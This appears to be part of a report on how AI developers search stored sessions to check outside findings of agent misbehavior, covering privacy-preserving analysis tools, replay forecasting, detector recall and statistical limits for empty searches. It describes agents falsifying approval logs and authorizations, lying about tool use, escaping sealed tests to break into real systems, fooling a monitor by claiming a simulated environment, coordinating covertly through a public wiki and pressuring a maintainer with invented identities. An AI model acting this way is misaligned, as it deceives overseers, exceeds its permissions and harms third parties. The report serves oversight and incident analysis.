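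Clio can also help a developer judge whether its existing monitoring is good enough to make a search unnecessary. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning 500,000 conversations were, and compared the ratings with the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers. Across groups of conversations, the ratings and flags correlated fairly well (0.71), but the researchers found gaps where they differed. For example, the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of conversations in a group devoted to unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. A developer could make the same comparison for agent sessions by having a model rate them for tampering.

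### Whether the summaries leak private details

Tamkin and colleagues' privacy tests measured accidental leaks, while Annamalai and colleagues tested deliberate attacks. They rebuilt Clio on their own computers and mixed artificial medical chats with real public ones. An attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and who could add conversations to the data, recovered the person's medical history from the published summaries in up to 65% of cases. When the attacker gave an answer, it was almost always right. In a larger collection of 100,000 chats, the attack exposed fewer people, but the answers were just as accurate. Clio's privacy-scoring model did not catch major leaks.

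The researchers did not attack Anthropic's live system. They reported the problem to Anthropic, which commented on the attack's feasibility, acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. For the August 2026 pilot, Anthropic also commissioned an outside privacy audit, and the auditors could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that the auditors did not consider an attacker who can both add conversations and read the summaries, as an outside researcher in the pilot might. Kairouz works at Google and helped design its competing system, but the group's experiment can be judged on its own merits.

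In a review after an outside finding, the danger depends mostly on who sees the output. An attacker learns nothing if the results stay with a few employees, but a developer takes a larger risk if it publishes detailed summaries to prove that it searched. The experiment also matters for accuracy, because text inside a conversation changed what the reading models wrote. Agent sessions contain web pages, emails and documents from many sources, and any of these could mislead a judge model in the same way, even unintentionally.

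### Formal guarantees

Google's researchers have tried to replace safeguards of this kind with a mathematical one called differential privacy. Its purpose is to make the published result almost the same whether or not any one record is in the data. Let *M* be a procedure that includes some randomness, and let *x* and *x′* be two datasets that differ by one record. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set of possible results *E*,

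Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with a person's conversation in the data as without it. This limits how much someone who sees the result can learn about whether that conversation exists.

Liu and colleagues built a system called Urania on this definition. It groups conversations with an algorithm that adds random noise, then adds noise to the size of each group and skips any group whose noisy size is below a threshold. Urania samples conversations from each remaining group, and a model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, keeps the most frequent keywords and has a model write a description from those keywords alone. In a similar step in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans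 for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026), the model receives only the keywords and a noisy group size, with an instruction not to claim that it has read any records.

Clio's privacy depends on models following instructions to leave out private details. Urania's privacy guarantee holds even if a model ignores its instructions, because each conversation can contribute only a few keywords to the counts.

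The same property limits what a developer can learn about a rare event from a search. Suppose there was either one altered log or none, and the developer thinks the two equally likely. With ε at 1 and δ at 0, the result of a differentially private search could move the developer's estimate that the log exists no higher than 73% and no lower than 27%. Better software would not remove this limit, because the definition of differential privacy restricts how much the result can depend on any one record.

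The limit loosens quickly with more cases. For two altered logs in separate conversations, the factor of 2.7 becomes 7.4, and for six it becomes about 400. If the developer asked for a single count with ε at 1, using the kind of noise that Urania adds to group sizes, a true count of 17 would be reported as between 15 and 19 about 93% of the time, which is accurate enough to show that the behavior occurs.

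The developer would want more than one count. Each further question about the same records uses up part of the total ε, so a developer that divided it equally among ten versions of its search description would have 0.1 for each. The noise would then typically be about 10, and a true count of 17 could easily appear as 5 or 30. The developer would do better to settle the search description on test transcripts first and use the whole ε on one question.

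The result also depends on what counts as a record. Urania protects single conversations. If the guarantee instead covers everything from one customer, 17 altered logs at the same insurance company are no easier to detect than one. Slides that Google presented at a USENIX conference in 2026 describe a system with this stronger protection, with ε set to 1 for each user in the step that discovers labels. An analyst can give a model any prompt, and the model labels each transcript. The analyst receives noisy counts, but neither the analyst nor the operator can see the transcripts. The system is most likely to withhold labels that apply to very few people. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) presents the approach as a way to study AI features that run on people's own devices.

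This design suits an outside finding better than Urania because the developer can ask any question, while Urania's descriptions mention only the most frequent keywords in a large group. The developer still could not learn from this design's output which customer to warn. Formal privacy guarantees are more useful once the investigation is over. The developer could then publish a noisy count of confirmed cases, which would show outsiders the approximate scale without revealing whether a particular customer was among them.

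### Looking for users whose mood worsens

Clio and Urania group conversations by topic. OpenAI instead started from users' reactions, searching for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) explains that judge models rated any problem the assistant had caused from 0 to 7 and quoted the evidence. Models then grouped the problems into common themes. The judges did not need to be told which failures to expect.

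Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The examples that Sheahan gives vary widely:

- A user felt an earthquake and asked where it was centered. The assistant confidently described a different earthquake and repeated the answer when the user questioned it.
- The assistant promised to work on a task in the background, gave delivery times and kept the user waiting for hours, although it could not do background work.
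- A user asked for a spreadsheet program to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and the program deleted entire rows. The user reported losing all of their data.
- The assistant helped a user who wanted to make a girl cry, with increasingly harsh tactics.
- The assistant polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams, after first advising against asking for money.
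- The assistant guaranteed that its prompts would get past another service's content filter, and they did not.
- The assistant ended eight replies in a row by asking whether the user wanted it to take the obvious next step.

The spreadsheet case shows why a user's reaction is useful evidence. The program would have looked normal to a reader who did not know what the user wanted, and only the user's complaint revealed the damage.

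Sheahan tested three OpenAI models as judges on conversations that human experts had labeled. GPT-5 did better than o3, and o3 better than o1, both at finding real problems without raising false alarms and at rating their severity. Much of the improvement came from missing fewer problems. She concluded that o1, then about a year old, had not been capable enough for this work. Problems were more common in the test set than in ordinary traffic, so any of the judges would raise more false alarms per true case in real use.

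Users' mood is a poor guide for most outside findings, because a customer who has not noticed an altered log has no reason to be upset. Even with the doubled rate, most violations are in conversations where mood does not worsen. If mood worsened in 5% of conversations, and those were twice as likely to contain a violation, they would contain less than 10% of all violations. The method is better at discovering problems nobody has described than at checking for a known one. It would suit an outside finding about a chatbot that upsets or misleads people during a conversation, since users often react to that.

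### Replaying conversations with another model

Unlike the methods above, which analyse what a model has already done, OpenAI's simulated deployment has a newer model write new replies to real ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues cut each conversation off after a user message, and a judge model checked the newer model's next reply for 20 kinds of failure. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, including real ones from after each release, which the researchers used to check how good the forecasts had been.

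The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI. Among types of forbidden content whose real rate changed by at least half, the replays correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, were right in 7.

A simpler forecast, that every failure would stay as common with GPT-5.4 as it had been with the previous model, was harder to beat. The replays came closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 failures, but were no better on average. Among the 11 failures where behavior had changed most, the replays were closer for 8. The table shows four of the forecasts, in failures per 100,000 replies.

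| Failure | Forecast from replays | Previous model's rate | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished work that it had not | 281.2 | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The replays underestimated the rate of this behavior 21-fold, and the previous model's rate was a much better guide. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so changes in what users were asking could not be the main cause. The researchers suspect that they had generated the replies with different software from what serves customers, and have since corrected this. With a perfect copy of the real environment,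 the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

The failure suggests that outside findings about agents could be harder to investigate. Calculator hacking depends on one tool, while an agent that alters a log depends on several, and on files that may have changed since the original session. Letting the model act on the real files could cause the harm that the researchers want to study.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools in their separate test on employees' coding sessions. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it had been at the time, examples of earlier tool results and read-only access to online services. They showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of each session and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these resources and 49.5% of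 the time when it had them, about what guessing would give.

Replays also avoid much of the artificiality that critics see in outside tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests in a large set of transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would therefore probably behave in a replay as it does in real use.

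### When a replay can answer an outside finding

A replay is most useful for estimating how often the invented developer's model alters a log in real working conditions, which is the number the developer knows least about. The developer could take the 143 sessions in which a reviewer refused a step, cut each one off just after the refusal, and have the model continue it 20 times with simulated tools, for a total of 2,860 runs. If the model altered the log in 1% of them, the forecast for all 500 such sessions would fall from 60 cases to about five. If it did so in 12%, the rate in the outside group's test, the developer could no longer dismiss the finding as artificial.

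The developer has to choose the sessions by their conditions, as in any search for a rare behavior. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and the forecast of 60 altered logs is one in about 830,000 sessions. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could deliberately include more of the risky situations and then correct the estimate for the oversampling.

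Sessions from an older model would also work, which helps if the developer has deleted those from the model in question or has only just released it. The developer could also test a fix by replaying the same sessions through a corrected version to see whether the alterations stop, without waiting for customers to find out.

Replaying a session produces outcomes that might have occurred, but it cannot show which one the customer got. If the model altered the log in 3 of 20 replays, the customer's own log may well be intact. If it altered none, the customer's log could still have been altered, because 20 clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. In the OECD's terms, a replay can reveal a hazard but cannot establish an incident, so a developer cannot use it to tell a particular customer whether their records are correct.

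A developer that can replay one of its own model's sessions usually has the rest of that session too. Checking how the session actually ended then takes less work and is more reliable than simulating new endings. It is also often less intrusive, because a realistic replay of an agent session may require a copy of the customer's files. For example, an insurance company that lets a developer check its approval log might not let the developer recreate its claims system for a replay.

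## Judging the result: matches, incidents and empty searches

Suppose the invented developer runs its detectors over all 20 million sessions it is allowed to search, not only those that meet the test conditions. If the tested rate of 12% carries over and the relevant sessions are equally common in every channel, those 20 million sessions contain about 24 altered logs.

### From 20 million sessions to 33 transcripts

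A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions would raise 200,000 false alarms in this traffic. The developer can reduce that number by flagging only the highest scores, but will then miss more real cases. Suppose the stricter detector catches 60% of altered logs and wrongly flags 1 harmless session in 10,000. A stronger, more expensive judge model then rereads the flagged sessions and keeps 90% of the true cases and 1% of the false alarms.

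| Stage | Altered logs | Harmless sessions | Share that are true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All searchable sessions | 24 | about 20 million | 0.0001% |
| After the detector | about 14 | about 2,000 | 0.7% |
| After the judge model | about 13 | about 20 | 39% |

Staff read 33 transcripts, and the expensive model reads only about 2,000. The two stages together have a recall of 54% (60% of 90%), so they miss about 11 of the 24 altered logs.

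If the 20 million sessions contained only two altered logs, staff would probably receive one of them among 20 false alarms. If they contained none, staff would still receive about 20 transcripts and have to reject them all. A search is therefore empty when people have read the flagged transcripts and confirmed no case.

Some contracts and privacy systems would let the developer see how many sessions were flagged but not open them. With 20 false alarms expected, a count of 33 or more would occur by chance only about 0.5% of the time, so the count alone would suggest that some cases were real. But if the judge model let through just under 1.7% of false alarms instead of 1%, a count of 33 would be normal even with no altered logs. Veterinary researchers have the same problem when they survey herds with imperfect tests. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes how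 to set a cutoff for the number of positive results. If the count is at or below the cutoff, a researcher can be, for example, 95% confident that the disease is rarer than a chosen level. A developer could set a similar cutoff, but it would need an accurate false alarm rate, which it gets by reading transcripts.

### Whether a match is the same behavior

For each of the 33 transcripts, staff have to decide whether the agent did what the outside group reported or something that only looks like it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list four ways a transcript posted online can mislead: the screenshot may be fake, the user may exaggerate, the behavior may be an ordinary error, or the transcript may come from an experiment. A developer reading its own records doesn't have to worry about fake screenshots or depend on the user's account, but it still has to rule out errors and experiments.

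Two of the collected cases show the difference between an error and something more like the outside finding. In one, a user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache. The tool misunderstood and ran a delete command on the whole drive, erasing years of photographs and client work. In the other, Claude wrote a message authorizing a deployment, deployed the website, and claimed when confronted that the user had written the message. The first case did more damage, but the second is much closer to an altered approval log because the model supplied an approval nobody had given.

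A reader can usually tell the two apart by comparing what the customer asked for, what the reviewer decided, what the agent changed and what it told the customer afterward. If the customer asked for a correction, the match is a false alarm. If the agent misread the reviewer's answer, the customer's log is wrong, but the match does not confirm the outside finding.

Some transcripts will remain doubtful. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told their judge model to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, and to give a score of 5 out of 9 only when the evidence was clear and an innocent explanation was less plausible. Of their 698 incidents, 516 received exactly 5 and only 30 received 7 or more, so most only just met the standard. A strict standard makes sense for a published count, but the developer could also warn customers about doubtful cases, since a customer can compare a log with a backup fairly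 quickly.

### Sessions that users staged

A session in deployment traffic can still be a test. Some users invent a company to see what an agent will do, and the outside group's own runs may be among the stored records. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model mistook some real ChatGPT conversations for tests, and many of these came from users who were informally testing ChatGPT or wanted help with school assignments.

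Signs that a conversation was staged include an account with no other work, invented names, and the same scenario repeated with small changes. The model's own opinion about whether it is being tested is unreliable. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found cases in which Gemini mistook a real conversation for a test and changed its answers as a result. So an agent that writes "this is probably a test" before altering a log may have altered a real log.

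A staged session adds little to the outside finding, because it shows again that the model can behave this way when someone sets up the situation. The developer should exclude it from both the count of real cases and the total number of sessions searched.

### When a hazard becomes an incident

In the OECD's terms, the outside group's test is a hazard, and an altered log in a customer's session is an incident only if it led to harm, directly or indirectly. For example, if a clerk at an insurance company pays a claim because the altered log shows an approval, the agent has contributed to the loss even though it didn't make the payment.

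The transcript will rarely show this, because it ends when the agent finishes its task, and the clerk may pay the claim a week later. Staff have to ask the customer what happened next. Suppose they ask about the 33 transcripts and get these results.

| What staff learn | Sessions | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer wanted the change, or the agent made an ordinary error | 17 | False alarm |
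| A user staged the session | 3 | Test, not deployment |
| The agent altered the log, and an employee restored it before anyone relied on it | 6 | Hazard (near miss) |
| The agent altered the log, and the customer paid a claim that the reviewer had refused | 3 | Incident |
| The agent altered the log, and the customer doesn't know if anyone relied on it | 4 | Confirmed behavior, harm unknown |

The last row needs its own category. If the developer recorded those four as hazards, it would be reporting that they caused no harm, which nobody had established.

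The ten confirmed cases matter even though they caused no known harm. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call such cases "real-world proofs of existence" because they show that a behavior can arise outside contrived experiments. One case is enough to show this and to justify a full retrospective review, even if no law requires a report.

A confirmed case is much weaker evidence of how common the behavior is. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* makes the same distinction in an annex on disease surveillance. If every test in a well-planned survey is negative, the disease is probably rarer than a chosen threshold, but one positive result doesn't show that it is more common than that. If the invented developer confirmed one altered log, the 95% range for the number in all 50 million sessions would be 1 to about 26. With 13 confirmed, it would be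 about 32 to 103. Both ranges assume that the unsearched sessions resemble the searched ones.

Attempts can be serious without causing harm. The UK's AI Security Institute catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and the Institute found no evidence of harm. Under the OECD's definitions this would be a hazard rather than an incident, although the agent acted in the real world and a person had to stop it.

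The definitions also leave room for disagreement about what counts as harm. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* labels the break-ins at three organizations an incident because it treats unauthorized access as harm in itself. By that reasoning, an unauthorized change to a customer's log might be an incident even if someone restored the log the same day. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* includes reversibility and the potential to recur among the characteristics of a harm. A developer can avoid much of this disagreement by recording, next to the label, what the agent changed, who relied on it and whether anyone could undo the change.

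### How the OECD's monitor labels such cases

The OECD's monitor of AI incidents labels a simulated finding and a collection of real cases differently. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that several models had schemed in controlled tests. The OECD labels that research a hazard because nobody had reported actual harm. In March 2026, news outlets covered nearly 700 cases that Shaffer Shane and colleagues had collected. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* labels that collection an incident because agents had deleted emails and files without permission.

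The contrast fits the definitions, but software assigned both labels. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small language model first discards unrelated news events, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents and hazards. The models then label each article about the event, and the event gets the most common label. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

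The monitor's labels can vary even between copies of the same article. Three outlets carried an article about the OpenAI and Apollo research under the same headline. The monitor labeled one copy a hazard and the other two "complementary information", its term for coverage that describes neither a hazard nor an incident. It labeled another article about the same tests an incident, on the grounds that the deception had already undermined trust. It labeled one article about the 700 real cases a hazard, and its stated reason was that the article reported no direct harm.

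Calling all 698 cases "incidents" also hides differences between them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues judged most of the harms to be limited, minor or easy to reverse, though in one case Claude Code destroyed a system that held two and a half years of student submissions. The label also doesn't mean that someone confirmed harm in each case. The researchers read only a selection of the posts and used a model to score them, which agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts had agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70). A developer classifying its own matches doesn't need to rely on such labels, because it has the session itself and can ask the customer.

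### What an empty search rules out

If staff read the flagged transcripts and find no altered logs, the developer still can't conclude that there were none. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains why the same is true of animal disease. Proving that a population is free of an infection would require a perfect test on every member, so researchers instead calculate how common the infection could be without being detected.

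The simplest way to do this is the rule of three. If a behavior occurs in a share *p* of sessions, the chance that *n* sessions contain no case is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing nothing is the one for which

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *n* is large, the solution is very close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons for complications that none of their patients had yet had. It works for samples of more than 30. After 300 operations without a death, the risk of death could still be as high as 1%.

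The rule assumes that every case in the sample would be noticed. If a search notices only a share *r* of them, the limit becomes

*p* ≈ 3 / (*r* × *n*)

For the invented developer, *r* is 0.54 and *n* is 20 million, so the limit is 3 divided by 10.8 million, or about 1 in 3.6 million sessions. At that rate, the 50 million sessions would contain about 14 altered logs. With perfect detectors, the limit would have been 1 in 6.7 million, or 7 or 8 altered logs.

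The recall figure is uncertain. If the developer measured 54% by running the detectors on 50 known cases and catching 27, the true recall could plausibly be from 40% to 67%. At 40%, the limit rises to about 19 altered logs. Human readers can also reject a true case by mistake, which lowers recall further, so the developer should include their review when it tests the process on known cases.

The 14 is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true number could well be zero. Drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that did not appear in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cautions that this can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The smaller the search, the higher the limit. The same review notes that regulators advise against calculating frequencies from voluntary reports. Customer complaints would be an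 equally poor basis for estimating how often agents alter logs.

OpenAI has published a calculation of this kind for a different question. Before looking at real conversations with GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that no new type of misalignment would occur in ChatGPT at or above a certain rate. They decided that a type had to appear at least ten times in their sample of about 700,000 for them to be sure of noticing it. They also allowed for up to ten new types and limited the chance of missing any of them to 5%. The resulting threshold was 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000, nearly seven times 3/*n*.

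The audit found no new type of misbehavior, which is reasonable evidence against a fairly common one if the audit catches everything that appears ten times. Support for that assumption was limited because the researchers could check it on only one new misbehavior, calculator hacking, which was relatively common. A behavior as rare as the altered logs in the forecast, at about 1 in 830,000 sessions, would on average appear less than once in a sample of that size. A developer that already knows what to look for can set a much lower limit, because one confirmed match is enough.

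### Sessions that the search did not cover

The figure of 14 altered logs in 50 million sessions assumes that the 30 million sessions outside the search are like the 20 million inside it. That is doubtful, because half of the searchable sessions come from the consumer app, which probably has few relevant sessions. If it has none, the search effectively covered 10 million of 35 million sessions, and the limit becomes about 1 in 1.8 million, which allows about 19 altered logs.

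Even that figure assumes that customers with zero data retention, and those who buy the model through a cloud provider, use it the same way logged customers do. If altered logs were twice as common among them, the same empty search would be compatible with about 33. The search contains no information about those customers, so it can't show how common altered logs are among them.

Results from one period also may not hold for another. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehavior often changed more from week to week under one model than it did when a new model replaced the old one, although updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain part of this. They also warn that new tools, new applications and seasonal habits change what people ask of a model. So an empty search of 90 days in spring is weaker evidence about autumn than about spring, particularly if customers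 have since given their agents new permissions.

The rule of three also assumes that sessions are independent, but a customer may run the same agent thousands of times with the same instructions. Suppose the 143 logged sessions with a refused step and an editable log came from 40 customers, and the behavior depends mostly on how a customer words its instructions. The developer then has 40 independent observations, so even with perfect detection, up to 7.5% (3/40) of customers with this setup could have an agent that alters logs.

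### What an empty search means for the tested rate

An empty search would still be strong evidence that the outside group's 12% rate does not hold in deployment traffic. If it did, the developer would expect to find about 13 altered logs, and the chance of finding none would be roughly 1 in 400,000.

For a more direct comparison, the developer can apply the rule of three only to sessions that met the test conditions. If there were 200 such sessions and the search confirmed no altered log, the rate under those conditions is probably below 3 / (0.54 × 200), or about 2.8%, well below the 7% to 20% range from the outside group's test. With 143 sessions, the limit is about 3.9%, still below that range. With 48, the number left if the developer deleted its logs after 30 days, the limit is about 12%, which falls within the range, so the search could not exclude the tested rate.

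This argument depends on the detectors working as well on customers' sessions as on the known cases. If agents altered customers' logs in ways the developer had not anticipated, recall might be 10% instead of 54%. The search would then find only two or three of the 24 altered logs on average, and would find none about 9% of the time. A detector tuned only to the outside group's transcripts may find nothing simply because customers' sessions look different.

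The behavior may be less common in real use than in the outside group's test even if the test was sound, because customers may give clearer instructions or their agents may have other ways to finish the task. The hazard remains, since the next customer's setup might be closer to the test.

### What to publish

A reader can't judge a search from its result alone. For claims that a drug caused no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients were studied, and for how long. A developer can answer the equivalent questions about a search in a short table without revealing anything about a customer. The table for the empty search would look like this.

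| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Behavior | An agent changes or deletes the record of a refused approval, or reports an approval that nobody gave. Corrections that the customer requested don't count. |
| Scope | 20 million of 50 million sessions |
| Dates | The 90 days before the outside group published its test |
| Exclusions | 5 million app sessions without permission, 10 million with zero data retention, 15 million on other companies' clouds |
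| Recall | 54%, from 27 of 50 known cases (plausible range 40% to 67%) |
| Number read | About 2,000 sessions flagged by the detector, of which the judge model passed 20 to staff |
| Result | No confirmed case. Rate in searched traffic probably below 1 in 3.6 million, with no limit for the rest. |

Developers are most likely to leave out the limit in the last row. *Surveillance of Wild Birds for Avian Influenza Virus* recommends that every survey with negative findings report the highest prevalence it could have missed. The same practice would make weak searches easy to recognize, because a developer that searched 100,000 sessions with 54% recall would have to publish a limit of about 1 in 18,000. If the search found cases, the developer would instead report the number confirmed and say how many caused harm, how many were near misses and how many remain unresolved.

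The developer should write down its definition, detectors and thresholds before it sees any matches. Otherwise it could later narrow the definition to exclude an embarrassing case. Williams and colleagues similarly registered their forecasts publicly before they examined the real rates. They later found that they had copied one earlier failure rate as 74 per 100,000 replies when it was 267.7. The error had made their method look better than it was, and they published the corrected comparison along with the original registration.

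If a developer publishes that its search found no altered logs and a customer later reports one in a session the search covered, the developer should withdraw the claim, add the session to its known cases and measure recall again. It should also work out why the detectors missed the log, since they may have missed others altered in the same way.

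## Retrospective reviews that developers have carried out

Anthropic and OpenAI each carried out a large retrospective review in the summer of 2026, and both published early results that turned out to be incomplete. Real break-ins prompted these reviews, whereas most outside findings come from simulations. But both companies, like the invented developer, had to choose which records to search and decide how far to trust the result.

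### Anthropic's review in July

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then checked whether its own models had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates.

| Date | What Anthropic did |
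|---|---|
| July 23 | Began the review, found transcripts in which Claude may have reached the internet, and stopped all cybersecurity tests |
| July 24 | Identified three incidents |
| July 27 | Contacted the three affected organizations and Irregular, the company that had built the tests |
| July 30 | Published its findings |

The review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have had internet access. In six of them, or about 1 in 23,500, a model got into a real organization's systems. In four of the six, the model attacked the same company. All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about it. The models attacked real systems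 as though they were part of the exercise. At the worst-affected company, a model gained access to several hundred rows of live data.

Anthropic dated the earliest of these runs to April, so the evidence had been in its records for about three months. The two organizations it had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything. This supports the argument that the developer may be the only party able to discover such a case, even when the victim has its own security staff.

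The review was fast partly because it was a search for connections to outside addresses, which leave a trace that software can look for. Falsified approval logs are harder to find because software cannot easily tell them from corrected ones.

### Why the first review missed a case

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts in July so that it could publish quickly, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the missing set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was going to investigate the incidents.

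The 141,006 figure therefore counted only the runs the agent had found, although readers could easily have taken it for all the relevant runs. Measuring a detector's recall on known cases would not have revealed this problem, because the missing transcripts never reached a detector. A developer can guard against it by comparing the list of transcripts with a separate record, such as the log of every test its computers ran.

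In the fourth incident, the model accidentally made its practice target unreachable, so it could no longer complete the task. It tried to abort eight times, but a fault in the test software kept the session running. It then got into someone else's system and read one person's private information. Anthropic considers this incident no more severe than the other three, partly because the model had tried to stop.

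Anthropic then searched much more widely, covering about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

That is a much stronger result than the one in July, but four known incidents are a small test of the method. A search that catches four out of four could still have a true recall as low as about 51%, and Anthropic already knew what these cases looked like. Without a better measure of recall, the rule of three cannot give a reliable limit from this result. The wording also does not rule out milder cases.

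Anthropic also tested whether the judge model that monitors its stored internal transcripts would have caught the first three incidents. In the incident that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 had published a harmful software package that ran on 15 outside computers. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

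OpenAI found in tests of its monitors that seeing the model's reasoning usually helps a judge. In another of the three incidents, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model had not written about it. A reviewer can run the judge with and without the reasoning and read the transcripts where the results differ.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models apparently believed the real systems were part of the exercise. Its researchers later replayed the Mythos 5 transcript from chosen points and added evidence that the target was real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favored continuing, and that it should not have inferred what they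 believed from what they wrote.

It took a day to establish that the break-ins had happened and more than a month to explain them. A developer that wants to warn victims quickly can first publish what the model did and explain why later.

### OpenAI's reviews after the Hugging Face break-in

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened. By then, Hugging Face had noticed and announced the attack. OpenAI then began to review what else its agents had done during training and testing.

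On July 28, OpenAI said the review had so far found nothing else as severe or as large. The review did find that the agents had used exposed login details to get into four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack, and into a few more accounts during other tests. The agents had also used public web services, such as sites for sharing snippets of text, without breaking into them.

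OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026) showed that the problem had begun much earlier. On May 12, an agent that should have been working alone left a note for other agents in an internal software service. The agents turned this service into a message board, and on May 26 one of them used it to reach the internet. An employee team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know how significant it was.

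OpenAI could have found part of the answer by asking its own staff. Searching transcripts doesn't replace asking employees what they have already seen, particularly in a company where several teams run the same models.

The review also found that tasks no OpenAI model had ever solved made the misbehavior more likely. The test that led to the break-in had 898 tasks, and 198 of them (22%) were of this kind, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A search description for this behavior should therefore include tasks that the agent can't complete, as Anthropic's fourth incident also suggests.

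Other testers discovered further cases. On July 29, two days after Anthropic contacted Irregular, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had also attacked a real website during a test. OpenAI (2026) reported this on August 4. Irregular had made a similar configuration mistake. OpenAI's earlier disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, which may have helped uncover this case, although OpenAI does not say so. On August 3, the UK's AI Security Institute told OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two of the unsanctioned actions the institute had catalogued.

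### What outsiders found

OpenAI's August 26 account gave a hypothetical example of agents leaving messages for each other on a website. Nine days later, the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, published a report on a real case, the German programming wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) says that the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history.

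According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and did not say when it had learned of the episode. The researchers noticed that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI. If the employees are right, OpenAI knew about the episode before outsiders discovered it and failed to disclose it.

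Within days, researchers had linked what appeared to be the same group of agents to at least 12 more websites, including a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built and a public FBI site for crime statistics (Nolan, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, 2026). The agents had permission to use the web, but they posted messages and used other people's access keys without authorization. Some of the activity fell outside the two months the first report covered.

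On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways, and said they had viewed only public information. The same day, the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into a Department of Education website (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). The department found no sign that its site was affected.

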